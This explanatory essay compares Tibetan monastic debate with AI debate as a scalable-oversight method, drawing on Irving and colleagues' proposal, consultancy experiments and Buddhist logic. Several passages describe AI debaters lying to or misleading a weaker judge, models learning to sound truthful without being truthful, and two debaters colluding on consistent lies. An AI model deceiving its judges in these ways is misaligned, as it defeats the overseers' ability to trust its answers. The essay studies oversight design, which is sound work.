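# Lessons for AI debate protocols from Tibetan monastic debate

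## Two practices called debate and why they can be compared

In Tibetan monastic debate, Buddhist monks study philosophy through question and answer. One monk sits and defends a thesis, while another stands and questions him, trying to make him contradict himself. AI debate, proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, has two AI systems argue over a question while a person or a weaker AI system decides which of them is right. The two practices arose independently, but both rely on a capable opponent, under fixed rules, to expose what is wrong with a claim.

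Tibetans have been refining their debate rules for more than eight centuries, while AI researchers have worked on theirs for only eight years. No published study appears to have tried the Tibetan rules with AI debaters, so for now any lessons from Tibetan debate for AI debate have to be inferred from two separate literatures.

### The oversight problem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed AI debate, gives the example of asking an AI system for a hundred-page summary of how well quantitative easing works. Under this policy, central banks buy bonds to hold down long-term interest rates. A reader who needs such a report usually cannot check it thoroughly. She can test a few figures and judge whether the prose is coherent, but she cannot read every study behind it and is unlikely to notice if the system left one out.

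The same difficulty affects training. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce whatever scores well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the scorers cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

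Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. Supervision is harder when answers have flaws too subtle for a person to spot unaided. A second system could point out those flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed, and so may the criticisms of those criticisms. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods by which people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.

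### Two debaters and a weaker judge

The 2018 proposal turns that regress of criticisms into a game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss.

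The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate follows a single line of argument, without listing every consideration about beaches and February temperatures. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice switches to Hawaii, for example, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

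Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain why one line of argument can be enough. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move is good, but he can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Similarly, if each debater always picks the most damaging reply available, the line they follow is evidence about all the lines they passed over. Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory, but they call it an analogy, and the proposal depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in actual debates. If it is, debate also helps the reader of the hundred-page report, because the debaters can show the judge only the passages they disagree about and leave the rest hidden.

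Debate in this form is mainly a training method. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate. The opposed rewards matter because they shape what the debaters learn during training. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but saw that this makes things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the rewards, so two debaters could both earn them by telling the judge consistent lies.

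The only experiment in the paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images. In that version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and keep to it. Without this rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player's share fell to 74.4 per cent. This was a toy experiment that involved no language, but it is some evidence that holding a debater to a stated position favours the truth. Defenders in Tibetan debate are also held to the positions they state.

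### Consultancy as the baseline

To find out what the second debater contributes, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge can question the consultant before deciding. In their experiment, judges answered hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories they had not read, while the debaters and consultants had the full text and could reveal short quotations from it. Each consultant had a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, replaced them, judges were equally accurate after debate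 and consultancy.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the expert tries to mislead half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. This everyday version is milder because nobody instructs the chatbot to defend a falsehood on half the questions. Requiring those falsehoods makes consultancy an easier baseline for debate to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes the requirement, so its consultancy differs from debate only in having no critic. The meaning of a claim that debate "beats consultancy" therefore depends on which version was the baseline.

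Recent results give the proposal some support when humans are the judges, but results with weaker AI models as judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, but did not improve after a consultancy. When weaker AI models judged, debate lowered their accuracy in some settings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out the gaps in the method as a research agenda for the institute's alignment team.

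### Debate in the Tibetan monasteries

Tibetans adopted debate from India along with Buddhism. Indian Buddhists argued against Hindu, Jain and materialist opponents, often in front of the local authorities. Dreyfus (2003), in *Tibetan Monastic Education*, writes that these debates could decide whether one group converted to the other's views. Perdue, in *Tibetan Buddhist Debate*, goes further and says that the loser had to adopt the winner's view. According to tradition, the Indian scholar Kamalaśīla defeated a Chinese Chan monk in a similar contest in Tibet at the end of the eighth century.

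The Tibetan style of debate took shape in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries at Sangpu, a monastery south of Lhasa. Its logicians, of whom Chapa Chökyi Sengé (1109–1169) is the best known, reworked the theories of the Indian philosopher Dharmakīrti. Sakya Pandita (1182–1251), a scholar of the Sakya school, noticed that the three replies open to a Tibetan defender departed from the Indian model, and he recommended changes. Monasteries of several schools ignored him, which Dreyfus takes as a sign of how far the Sangpu style had spread.

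Most of what outsiders know of the practice comes from a later school, the Geluk, which follows the teacher Tsongkhapa (1357–1419) and has been the dominant order since the seventeenth century. Its great centres were the monasteries of Drepung, Sera and Ganden, near Lhasa. Newland's *Debate Manuals (Yig cha) in dGe lugs Monastic Colleges* explains that each monastery consisted of several colleges, each with its own abbot and debate manuals. Monks were expected to uphold the positions in their college's manuals against rival colleges. Since 1959 Tibetan exiles have rebuilt these institutions in India.

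Even at a monastery like Sera, only a minority of monks debated. Newland cites a mid-twentieth-century count for one of its colleges, where 800 of the 2,800 monks were students. Few of those students finished their studies. According to Dreyfus, who trained as a monk for many years and was the first Westerner to earn the highest Geluk degree, a beginner might start with several hundred classmates and end with ten or fifteen.

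A beginner usually spends the first three years learning how to debate. He works through the Collected Topics, a set of manuals that start with the logical relations between colours and go on to inclusion, exclusion and the main categories of Buddhist thought. Some of the exercises are brainteasers. He also studies the theory of knowledge and the kinds of evidence. He then moves on to the great Indian treatises, learning their verses by heart and debating them with his classmates. The whole course, up to the examination for the title of geshe, takes twenty to twenty-five years.

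Before 1959, monks at Sera debated for eight hours or more a day during debate sessions, according to a timetable that Dreyfus reproduces from the memories of Geshé Rabten, one of Sera's scholars. They debated from seven to ten in the morning, from eleven to one, from two to four, and from half past eight to half past nine at night, with a short debate around evening prayers. The exact times are uncertain, since few monks owned a watch. The year had eight debate sessions, five lasting a month and three a fortnight. Between sessions, the monks memorised texts and read commentaries with their teachers.

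Monks debate in pairs, or in a formal session in which a whole class can question one or two defenders. The defender is accountable for what he asserts, while the challenger has no thesis to defend but must ask well-formed, relevant questions. The challenger wins most clearly when the defender contradicts his own starting thesis, and the parties normally need no referee to see this.

According to Perdue, Tibetan monks debate to defeat misconceptions, establish a view they can defend, and clear away objections to it. These purposes serve a religious aim, since Buddhists hold that suffering comes from misunderstanding how things are. Tibetan scholars disagree about the method. By Dreyfus's account, some see debate mostly as a way to absorb the great texts, while others see it as a form of inquiry in its own right. The first group accepts a quotation as settling a point, but the second takes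 it as a sign that the debater has run out of arguments.

### How far the comparison reaches

Tibetan monastic debate and AI debate can be compared because they work in similar ways. Both give the job of finding errors to someone who wants to find them. Both also break a dispute into small steps that an onlooker can follow, and penalise a speaker who changes his position mid-argument.

Neither side seems to have drawn this parallel. Irving and colleagues cited courtrooms and competitive debating as human precedents. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) tries to model AI debates formally and relates them to two-player games and to schemes for splitting a hard task into easier ones. AI debate's closest link to a religious tradition of argument may be that one of the nineteen participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues had spent six years studying Jewish legal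 reasoning.

Riegl and van Vugt, in *A Computational Cognitive Model of Reasoning in Tibetan Buddhist Monastic Debate*, simulated the practice on a computer, but their interest was in human reasoning and education. *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (Sangpo and Green, 2026) is an interview that Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI recorded with Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, a monk of Ganden. He discusses compassion, interdependence and the geshe curriculum, but does not mention either kind of debate. His closest remark is that if a robot lifts weights for you, your own muscles do not grow, and he thinks the same is true of the mind. He offers this as a caution about relying on AI in general, not as a view on how to supervise it.

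The largest difference between the practices is that monasteries hold debates for the sake of the debaters, while AI debate needs the result to be right. A monk who loses while defending a thesis has learned something, and he can defend the same thesis the next day. Before 1959, monks could not fail most examinations. AI debate also changes the debaters, since the result feeds back into their training, so a judge who rewards the wrong side trains the model to argue for falsehoods.

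The monks have also memorised the same root texts and learned the same definitions, and members of one college share a manual. A challenger can therefore count on his opponent to accept certain premises, or can at least make it embarrassing to deny them. The opening phase, in which the two parties establish what they agree on, is still delicate, and Dreyfus says it is most delicate when they come from different traditions or monasteries. The judge of an AI debate may share very little with the debaters. She may not know the subject, and the two models do not have to accept any common body of texts.

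Most importantly, the judge in an AI debate does not know the answer. AI debate is meant for questions that nobody available can settle independently, yet it must still produce a verdict or a reward. Experimenters use questions with known answers only because they could not otherwise score the judge. Monks also argue over many open questions, but they accept their tradition's central conclusions, can consult teachers and commentaries, and can end a debate in stalemate without harm.

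For these reasons, the long success of debate in the monasteries is weak evidence that its rules would help such a judge. It shows that the rules can train scholars and keep an argument orderly over many steps, but not whether someone unfamiliar with the subject could use them to identify the truth. The Tibetan rules can supply hypotheses for the design of AI debate, each of which needs its own test. The digit experiment is a fair model for such a test. The experimenters kept the judge and the images the same, changed the rule about committing to a false digit, and counted how often the honest player won.

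## A debate on impermanence, move by move

Buddhists hold that all things are impermanent, and Geluk scholars define the impermanent as "that which is momentary". Dreyfus uses a debate about this definition to show how the Tibetan rules work. In his example, the defender says that a momentary thing is one that lasts for only a brief moment, and the challenger tries to make him take it back.

### Agreeing on the terms

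The challenger opens with a short invocation of Mañjuśrī, the bodhisattva of wisdom, and then asks a question that sets the topic. The defender's answer, called the root thesis, is the position the challenger will attack. Before attacking it, the challenger may ask what the defender means. Tibetans call this stage the preparation, which is meant to find a starting point that both monks accept.

In the example, the challenger asks whether the moment in the definition is brief or longer. The defender says it is brief, and this becomes his root thesis. The challenger thinks he has enough information and asks nothing more.

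Although this stage looks cooperative, the challenger is trying to get a definite answer that the defender cannot get out of later. Dreyfus says that the challenger has to hide his real point while the defender tries to guess it. At first the challenger speaks so quietly that the audience can barely hear him, and he often leans towards the defender as if out of respect. Once he thinks he has what he needs, he wraps his upper robe around his waist, stands tall and claps loudly as he makes his points. In the geshe examinations the defender also marks the change, holding his hat in his hands while the two establish the terms and putting it back on when he is ready to answer.

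Many arguments go wrong because the parties skip this stage. The Buddhist nun Thubten Chodron, who teaches a course based on Perdue's debate textbook, uses the example of racial bias in *Practicing the defender's answers* to discuss why debaters need to agree on what their words mean. Two people who disagree about whether a decision was biased may agree on every fact about it and differ only over what "biased" means.

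An AI debate could start with a similar stage, but the judge would have to take part in it. Otherwise, two models could settle on a meaning of "effective" that she would not have chosen, and then argue correctly about a question she did not ask. She also cannot rely on the debaters to point out every important ambiguity, since one of them may plan to exploit it.

### The three replies

After the preparation, the challenger argues mainly by drawing consequences from what the defender has accepted. A consequence has the form "it follows that S is P, because S is R", where S is the subject, P the predicate and R the reason. It depends on the premise that whatever is R is P, which the challenger usually leaves unsaid. Tibetans call this premise the pervasion. In Perdue's example of the underlying reasoning, sound is impermanent because it is a product, and the pervasion is that all products are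 impermanent.

If S is R, and whatever is R is P, then S is P. So a defender who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise, and the rules require him to say which. He has three replies.

| Reply | What the defender does | A consequence that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| "I accept" | Accepts that S is P | Dogs are animals, because they are mammals |
| "The reason is not established" | Denies that S is R | Dogs are intelligent, because they are primates |
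| "There is no pervasion" | Denies that whatever is R is P | Dogs are primates, because they are mammals |

The second and third examples are Dreyfus's. In the second, the reason given for dogs' intelligence is false, because dogs are not primates. In the third, the reason is true, since dogs are mammals, but an animal can be a mammal without being a primate.

A defender who gives either negative reply rejects the argument but may still believe its conclusion. Someone who thinks dogs are highly intelligent should still reply that the reason is not established when the reason given is that dogs are primates. Perdue explains "I accept" as accepting the argument along with its conclusion, so a defender who says it just because he likes the conclusion might find himself committed to the view that dogs are primates.

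Some arguments, such as "dogs are fish, because they are primates", have both faults. In *The defender's response*, Chodron (2019) teaches an order for the answers and stresses establishing the reason first. If defenders keep to that order, answering "there is no pervasion" also implies that they do not dispute the reason.

The reply also determines what the challenger has to do next. If the defender denies the reason, the challenger needs a new argument that S is R. If the defender denies the pervasion, the challenger has to defend the general premise. The table of contents of Perdue's textbook, which the bookseller Namse Bangdzo reproduces, has a section on how the challenger should respond to each of the defender's answers.

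### The mountain

The challenger's first consequence, which Dreyfus calls the root consequence, restates the thesis: things last for only a short moment, because they are momentary. The defender accepts it, because the other two replies would be hard to defend. If he said that the reason is not established, he would be denying the fundamental Buddhist view that things are momentary. If he said that there is no pervasion, he would be denying that momentary things last only briefly, although he has just defined "momentary" that way.

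The challenger then points to a mountain. He says it follows that this mountain lasts only a short moment, because it is momentary. If the defender accepts this too, the challenger reminds him that the mountain has been there for millions of years. He asks whether the defender has never seen an object or a person older than a moment.

A determined defender could hold out here. Dreyfus explains that scholars from other Tibetan schools would distinguish between reality, in which nothing has duration, and thought, in which things must have it. On their view, the mountain is really a succession of similar moments, which creates the false but useful impression of something that lasts. Geluk scholars interpret momentariness in a more commonsense way. They say a thing is momentary because it has temporal parts and constantly changes, so a mountain can be momentary and also very old. They often use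 the mountain argument against the other schools. The challenger in the example is pushing the defender towards the Geluk view without having to state it.

If the defender does hold out, the challenger can claim to have forced him into an absurd position. Debaters would rather end with a contradiction, because it is hard to tell an absurd claim from one that is surprising but true. But the challenger can reach a contradiction only if the defender concedes something.

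Suppose he does, and agrees that some objects are older than a moment. The challenger replies that the mountain must then last for more than one moment, because it is older than a moment. The defender has already granted the reason, so he can resist only by attacking the pervasion. He might say that being older than a moment is different from lasting for more than a moment. The challenger has to defeat this distinction. If he does, the defender must accept that the mountain lasts for more than one moment.

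The challenger now repeats the root consequence. The defender accepted it at first, but he cannot accept it again because he has just admitted an exception. One way out is to deny the reason and say that not all things are momentary, which starts a new debate. The challenger may remark that he thought the defender was a Buddhist. The defender may answer that he knows what Dharmakīrti would say, and would like to see whether the challenger can prove it. Dreyfus allows that a defender can succeed by arguing against a basic tenet of his own religion.

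If the challenger forces the defender to withdraw the denial, the defender can only reply, "there is no pervasion". He is then saying that a momentary thing need not be brief, which contradicts his thesis. The challenger strikes his left palm with the back of his right hand and declares that the root thesis is finished. According to Perdue, a challenger shouts "Tsa!" ("finished") when the defender contradicts an earlier claim, and shouts it three times when that claim is the root thesis.

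The challenger won by keeping track of the defender's commitments, the statements he had accepted and could be held to later. By the end, the defender had accepted that all things are momentary, that momentary things last only a brief moment, and that the mountain lasts longer than that. These three statements cannot all be true. The challenger did not have to show which one was false, and what such a contradiction proves is a separate question.

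An outsider who knew nothing about theories of impermanence could still notice that the defender answered the same consequence with "I accept" the first time and "there is no pervasion" the second. But the challenger could only reach that contradiction by defeating the distinction between being older than a moment and lasting for more than one. The outsider may not know enough about the subject to tell whether the challenger deserved to win that exchange. If an AI debate followed the same rules, a weak judge could probably spot the final contradiction but would have difficulty judging the steps that led to it.

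### Bad questions, long answers and slow ones

A defender who must choose among three replies is vulnerable to unfair questions, so the rules require those replies only when the consequence is well formed. Dreyfus gives two examples of questions that are not well formed. If the challenger asks whether humans have male or female sexual organs, the defender cannot answer until someone specifies which humans. If the challenger asks "Did you bring back the computer you stole?", a defender who answers yes or no admits to theft. In such cases the defender may object that "the subject is faulty".

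Any AI debate that used the three replies would also need this objection. Otherwise a dishonest debater could ask whether the writer of a report has corrected the error in her second chapter, and either answer would concede that there was an error. The harder problem is deciding when an objection is justified. Most words are somewhat ambiguous, so a debater in trouble could call every awkward question faulty. Monks who have studied the same texts can usually recognise this as a dodge, but a judge from outside the subject may not. It might help to require the objecting debater to state the two meanings and give one of the three replies under each. Giving the same reply under both would show that the ambiguity made no difference.

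A defender in difficulty often tries to explain himself instead of giving one of the three answers, beginning with "What I really mean is...". The other monks do not accept this. The challenger may tell him to stop talking and answer, or mock him by pretending that a great teacher is about to deliver a sermon. A defender can easily change his thesis while claiming to clarify it, so there is reason to be strict, even if this can seem harsh. When the challenger points to the mountain, for instance, the defender might explain that by "brief" he meant brief compared with the age of the universe, which he should have said during the preparation.

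Defenders must also answer quickly. If one hesitates, the challenger claps three times and calls "chir, chir, chir", from the Tibetan for "why". In a formal debate the audience joins in. If the defender still says nothing, they may ask whether he is present or absorbed in meditation. The challenger then supplies the missing information or simplifies his point until it is so clear that the defender has to respond. If this fails, someone in the audience will probably answer for him, which is humiliating.

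Speed is a reasonable test of a student. Dreyfus says Tibetan scholars want knowledge to be immediately accessible, so that a monk who only knows where to look something up has not really learned it. But speed is a poor test of a thesis, because a monk can be right and still need a minute to see why. Designers of AI debates usually limit the debaters' words instead of their time. They might do better to copy the challenger's habit of restating his point more simply when the defender does not answer. A restatement simple enough to leave the defender no excuse for silence would probably also be clearer to the judge.

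### Unequal liability

All these pressures fall on the defender, who is also the only one accountable for the truth of what he says. Dreyfus quotes Perdue's remark that the challenger "is not subject to reprisal for the questions he raises". His questions must follow from what came before, but he does not have to believe what he proposes. A Geluk challenger who suggests that the mountain lasts for only a short moment does so because he thinks the suggestion is false.

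Perdue explains the difference by comparing consequences with syllogisms. In this tradition a syllogism is a thesis and a reason stated together, and a monk who states one is making something like a promise that it is his best effort at a true argument. When he states a consequence, he is only showing what follows from someone else's assertions and makes no such promise.

This arrangement lets a critic test a thesis without having a theory of his own. Anyone who knows that mountains are old can test the claim that momentary things last only briefly, even if he cannot define "momentary" himself. The disadvantage is that a challenger can refute a thesis without showing what to believe instead. In individual debates, though, the two monks may swap roles before they finish.

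In the AI debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters state and defend an answer. The Tibetan arrangement seems better suited to checking a single piece of work, such as one model's report when the developer has no rival report to compare it with. It is less suitable when the judge must choose between two answers. If the defender of the first answer contradicts himself, nobody has yet questioned the second, so the judge would need another debate with the roles reversed.

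Exempting an AI challenger from all responsibility for the truth would also be risky. The Tibetan challenger introduces at least one fact, the age of the mountain. This does no harm in a monastery courtyard, where everyone knows that mountains are old. In an AI debate, the challenger might introduce a false statistic that the judge cannot check. The defender could reply that the reason is not established, but the judge would then have to choose between two assertions, one of them from a speaker that isn't responsible for whether its claims are true. An AI challenger could have no thesis to defend and still be held responsible for the facts it introduces.

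### A fourth reply

The Indian rules required a more specific answer from a defender who rejected the general premise. He had to say whether the reason was contrary or inconclusive, which gave him four possible replies in all. Sakya Pandita noticed that Dharmakīrti's tradition has no equivalent of the Tibetan reply "there is no pervasion".

The reason in "Dogs are primates, because they are mammals" is inconclusive, since some mammals are primates and others are not. The reason in "Dogs are primates, because they are canines" is contrary. No canine is a primate, so it proves that dogs are not primates. A Tibetan defender who keeps to the three replies gives the same answer to both.

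The Indian distinction fits the theory of what makes a reason good. Tillemans (2008), in *Introduction*, an overview of Buddhist argumentation, lists the three tests that logicians applied from Dharmakīrti onwards. The subject must have the property given as the reason. That property must occur only among things that also have the predicate, and it must be wholly absent from things that lack the predicate. A defender who says that the reason is not established is saying that it fails the first test. If the reason passes that test but the pervasion fails, the reason is inconclusive when it occurs both among things that have the predicate and among things that lack it, and contrary when it occurs only among things that lack it.

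When the Tibetans merged the two replies, they lost information about how strong the objection is. A defender who says "there is no pervasion" is committed only to there being some R that is not P. If he calls the reason contrary, he is committed to no R being P and, once he has also granted that S is R, to S not being P. The challenger can therefore tell what the defender thinks of the conclusion from the contrary reply, but not from the merged one. He also can't tell whether his reason is worth rescuing. If it were merely inconclusive, he could try making it more specific, but that wouldn't help if no R is P.

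In practice the loss is only partial. Chodron (2019), in *A defender's four answers*, reviews four responses to a full consequence and explains the difference between "there is no pervasion" and "the pervasion is opposite". So some debaters in the Tibetan style learn to identify a contrary reason, even though Dreyfus lists only three replies.

Sakya Pandita had general grounds for preferring the Indian rules. He had studied for years with scholars from India, Nepal and Kashmir, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sakya Paṇḍita* describes his disdain for ideas he called "Tibetan" innovations. The chapter on debate in his *Gateway to Learning*, a guide to scholarship, draws on Dharmakīrti. In his view, debate proper was a contest between people who held different tenets. Hugon (2011), in *Philosophical argumentation in the Tibetan Buddhist tradition*, notes that he did not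 count the debates monks used for teaching as debate proper.

His idea of debate may make the fourth reply more useful. Classmates who have learned the same definitions can often guess why a defender has denied the pervasion. An opponent from another school has less to go on, and so does the judge of an AI debate. The Indian version looks like the better one to copy for AI debate, since it adds only a word or two to the debater's reply and lets the judge know whether the argument is incomplete or supports the opposite conclusion.

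### What the replies show and what they hide

The three replies are useful for AI debate mainly because they locate the disagreement at every step. In an ordinary debate, a speaker can respond to an argument with five premises by attacking one and ignoring the other four. The judge then has to guess whether he accepts those four or is avoiding them. Under the Tibetan rules, a defender who answers a well-formed consequence either concedes the point or names the premise he disputes. A judge could therefore list at any moment what the defender has accepted and what is still in question.

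In a debate about the previous section's report on quantitative easing, one model might argue that the policy raised employment because it lowered long-term interest rates. If the other replies that the reason is not established, the judge should look at the evidence on interest rates. If it replies that there is no pervasion, she should look at whether lower interest rates raise employment. Either way, she can skip most of the report's hundred pages. This benefit is an inference from how the rules work, and an experiment would have to show that judges who receive such replies make better decisions.

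The same example shows a problem with using pervasions, which allow no exceptions, to argue about economics. They suit monks' debates about definitions, because a single exception refutes a definition, but most economic claims have exceptions. Lower interest rates may usually raise employment without always doing so. A defender could therefore truthfully answer "there is no pervasion" to almost any argument about the economy, and the judge would learn very little. The challenger could claim instead that the policy *probably* raised employment, but then the two models would need a way to argue about how probable it was, and the three replies do not provide one.

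A defender also cannot say how sure he is. Suppose he accepts ten statements and is 95 per cent confident of each. If the chances of error are independent, he should be only about 60 per cent confident that all ten are true. But he has accepted each one outright, and the challenger can hold him to all ten.

One Geluk practice makes it even harder to remain unsure. A challenger may leave out the reason and say only, "It follows that the mountain lasts for only a short instant." The defender can accept this or ask "why?", which counts as refusing it. If he refuses, the challenger may immediately state that the mountain does *not* last only a short instant, and the rules require the defender to accept. A defender who does not know has thus committed himself to an opinion. Shākya Chokden, a fifteenth-century scholar of the Sakya school, seems to have objected to these shortened consequences and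 wanted debaters to use only the full form with a reason.

Hugon explains that Chapa, the logician who did so much to shape the Sangpu style, distinguished between someone who knows a premise, someone who has forgotten it, and someone who has never known it. The first needs to hear nothing, the second needs a reminder, and the third needs a proof. For example, a man who knows that smoke means fire, but has forgotten that there is smoke on the hill, needs only a reminder about the smoke. Chapa considered the combinations and arrived at eight ways of stating a proof, each suited to what the listener already knows about the two premises.

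This was advice for the person offering the proof, but it also exposes an ambiguity in the replies. A defender who says that the reason is not established may know that it is false, or may never have come across it. To a judge, the reply is evidence against the premise in the first case but only a request for proof in the second. An AI debater could add whether it considers the premise false or merely unproved, though the judge would still have to decide whether it was telling the truth.

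Short replies also leave little room for legitimate distinctions. Liberman, a sociologist who spent three years at Tibetan monastic universities observing and filming debates, argues that their formal structures "both empower and constrain thinking". In the debate about the mountain, for example, a scholar who separates reality from thought would want to say that the mountain lasts only a moment in one sense and millions of years in another. None of the three replies expresses this, and the other monks will not listen to an explanation. He can object that the question is ambiguous, but the challenger will say that they settled the meaning of "momentary" during the preparation.

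The defender can still deny a pervasion by drawing a distinction, as he does when he separates being older than a moment from lasting for more than one moment. This works when the distinction breaks the link between a reason and a predicate, but not when a word in his own thesis turns out to have two meanings. That happens often with difficult questions, and to honest debaters as easily as to dishonest ones. An AI protocol could let a debater introduce a distinction late if it also states which meaning applied in each of its earlier commitments. This would be easy for a debater that had been consistent. If the debater had been relying on both meanings, the judge would have a good chance of seeing where it switched.

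## Refutation from the opponent's own premises

In the debate about the mountain, the challenger relied on statements the defender had accepted and never had to show which was false. Indian and Tibetan logicians disagreed about what such a victory achieves. Some held that it can prove a positive conclusion if the premises are good enough. Others aimed only to leave the opponent unable to defend his position. This matters for AI debate because a judge needs to know whether an answer is true, and a debater that contradicts itself may still have given the right answer.

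### The three circles

The stock example is a consequence about sound: "It follows that sound is not produced, because it is permanent." "Produced" means brought about by causes. Buddhists hold that sound is produced and impermanent, so a Buddhist challenger believes neither the reason nor the conclusion. His opponent thinks sound is permanent, as some Hindu philosophers did.

The consequence traps a defender who holds three views:

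- Sound is permanent.
- Whatever is permanent is not produced.
- Sound is produced.

Tibetans call these the three circles. If sound is permanent, and nothing permanent is produced, then sound is not produced, so the three views cannot all be true. Each of the three replies makes the defender give up one of them. If he accepts the conclusion, he gives up the view that sound is produced. If he says that the reason is not established, he gives up the view that sound is permanent. If he says that there is no pervasion, he gives up the view that nothing permanent is produced.

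A defender who holds only two of these views can escape. Someone who thinks that sound is permanent and has no causes can accept the consequence, and a Buddhist can reply that the reason is not established. The challenger therefore has to get the defender to commit to all three views before the consequence will work. In practice, monks use the expression "three circles" more loosely, for any mistake in a defender's answer.

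### Turning a consequence into a proof

A challenger can also reverse the consequence to get an argument he believes himself. "Sound is not produced, because it is permanent" becomes "sound is not permanent, because it is produced". In general, "S is Q, because it is P" becomes "S is not P, because it is not Q". The pervasion also reverses, from "nothing permanent is produced" to "nothing produced is permanent".

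In the reversed argument, the challenger keeps two of the three circles and uses them to reject the view that sound is permanent. But the contradiction alone gives no reason to keep those two. A defender could instead hold on to the permanence of sound and conclude that sound has no causes. To turn the refutation into a proof, the challenger needs some other reason to trust the premises he keeps.

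Chapa (Phya pa in Hugon's spelling), the twelfth-century logician of Sangpu, set out what that reason must be. According to *Universals, Demons' Pots, and Demons' Permanent Pots* (Hugon 2020), he considered a consequence genuine if the opponent could neither reject a premise nor comfortably accept the conclusion, and fallacious otherwise. But a genuine consequence proves something only if perception or sound inference has established its pervasion and ruled out its conclusion. In the example, someone must have established that permanent things are not produced and that sound is produced. Dharmakīrti had likewise accepted consequences as a means of proof only when they pointed to a correct argument in reverse.

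Chapa's example of a hill with smoke shows both forms. *Argumentation theory in the early Tibetan epistemological tradition* (Hugon 2012) gives the direct proof, which is that smoke always comes with fire, as it does in a kitchen, and this hill has smoke. To an opponent who denies that there is a fire, Chapa could instead say that where there is no fire there is no smoke, as in the ocean, and that the opponent himself says there is no fire on the hill. The opponent would then have to accept that there is no smoke, although he can see it. Perception rules out that conclusion, so if smoke always comes from fire, the consequence proves that there is a fire on the hill.

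Perception cannot always help, as another of Chapa's examples shows. The opponent believes that a demon's pot exists and is permanent, and the challenger says it follows that the pot is impermanent, because it exists. Chapa treats the pervasion, that whatever exists is impermanent, as established for both debaters, so the opponent has no good reply and the consequence is genuine. But the challenger has learned nothing about the pot. No human can inspect it, so nobody can rule out that it is impermanent, and the opponent could later change his mind and accept that it is.

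Many claims in an AI debate are like the demon's pot, because the judge cannot check them. She can see that a debater has run out of consistent answers, but by Chapa's standard she is not yet entitled to draw a conclusion.

### What the listener has to know already

Chapa's theory of proof also covers the person who hears it. He thought that nobody can acquire knowledge merely by being told something. Hugon gives the example of telling her audience that she has a million yen in her wallet. Even if she has the money and they believe her, they do not *know* this, because they have neither seen the money nor inferred from evidence that it is there.

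On this view, someone who offers a proof must already have established its conclusion for himself. He can only point the listener to the evidence, and she must draw the conclusion herself. He need only remind her of a premise she has forgotten, but he must prove any premise she has never known.

Suppose a speaker wants to show that sound is impermanent because it is produced, but the listener does not know that sound is produced. He can argue that whatever happens only occasionally has a cause, as a pot does, and that sound happens only occasionally. If she also does not know that produced things are impermanent, he must prove that too, and the argument grows from two premises to four. In Chapa's examples, these extra proofs always rest on things the listener once knew. Hugon suggests this may reflect an unstated limit on how complicated a proof should become.

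Such a limit is reasonable. If every premise needed a proof with two premises of its own, the tenth level down would contain 1,024 premises. In a debate, the judge doesn't have to check most of them, because the debaters need to pursue only the ones they dispute. But the chain of premises they follow must still end in something the judge can check. If a debater ends it with an unsupported statistic, the judge can't check it, just as she couldn't check a claim that there is a million yen in the speaker's wallet, to use Chapa's example.

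Chapa also thought it was a mistake to state what the listener already remembers. He considered the objection that nobody could then argue correctly without reading minds, since even a listener who says what she knows may be pretending. He accepted that a speaker who guesses wrong about what the listener remembers has not given a correct proof, but he did not think this should stop anyone from debating. This is less of a problem in an AI debate with a human judge. Unlike an opponent, the judge has no reason to pretend, so the debaters can ask her which premises she needs them to support.

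### Does a critic need premises of his own?

Chapa wanted established premises, but some Buddhists thought a critic could do without them. The dispute arose within Madhyamaka, the school of the philosopher Nāgārjuna, who lived around 200 CE. Its members hold that all things are empty, meaning that nothing exists by its own nature. Buddhapālita defended this view around 500 by drawing unacceptable consequences from rival positions. Bhāviveka, a younger philosopher, objected that Buddhapālita should also have offered independent proofs. Candrakīrti took Buddhapālita's side in the seventh century.

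Tibetans later named the two camps after their methods. Svātantrikas, from the Sanskrit for "autonomous", require independently established premises, while Prāsaṅgikas, from the word for "consequence", consider the opponent's premises sufficient. Tsongkhapa, whom the Geluk school follows, sided with Candrakīrti.

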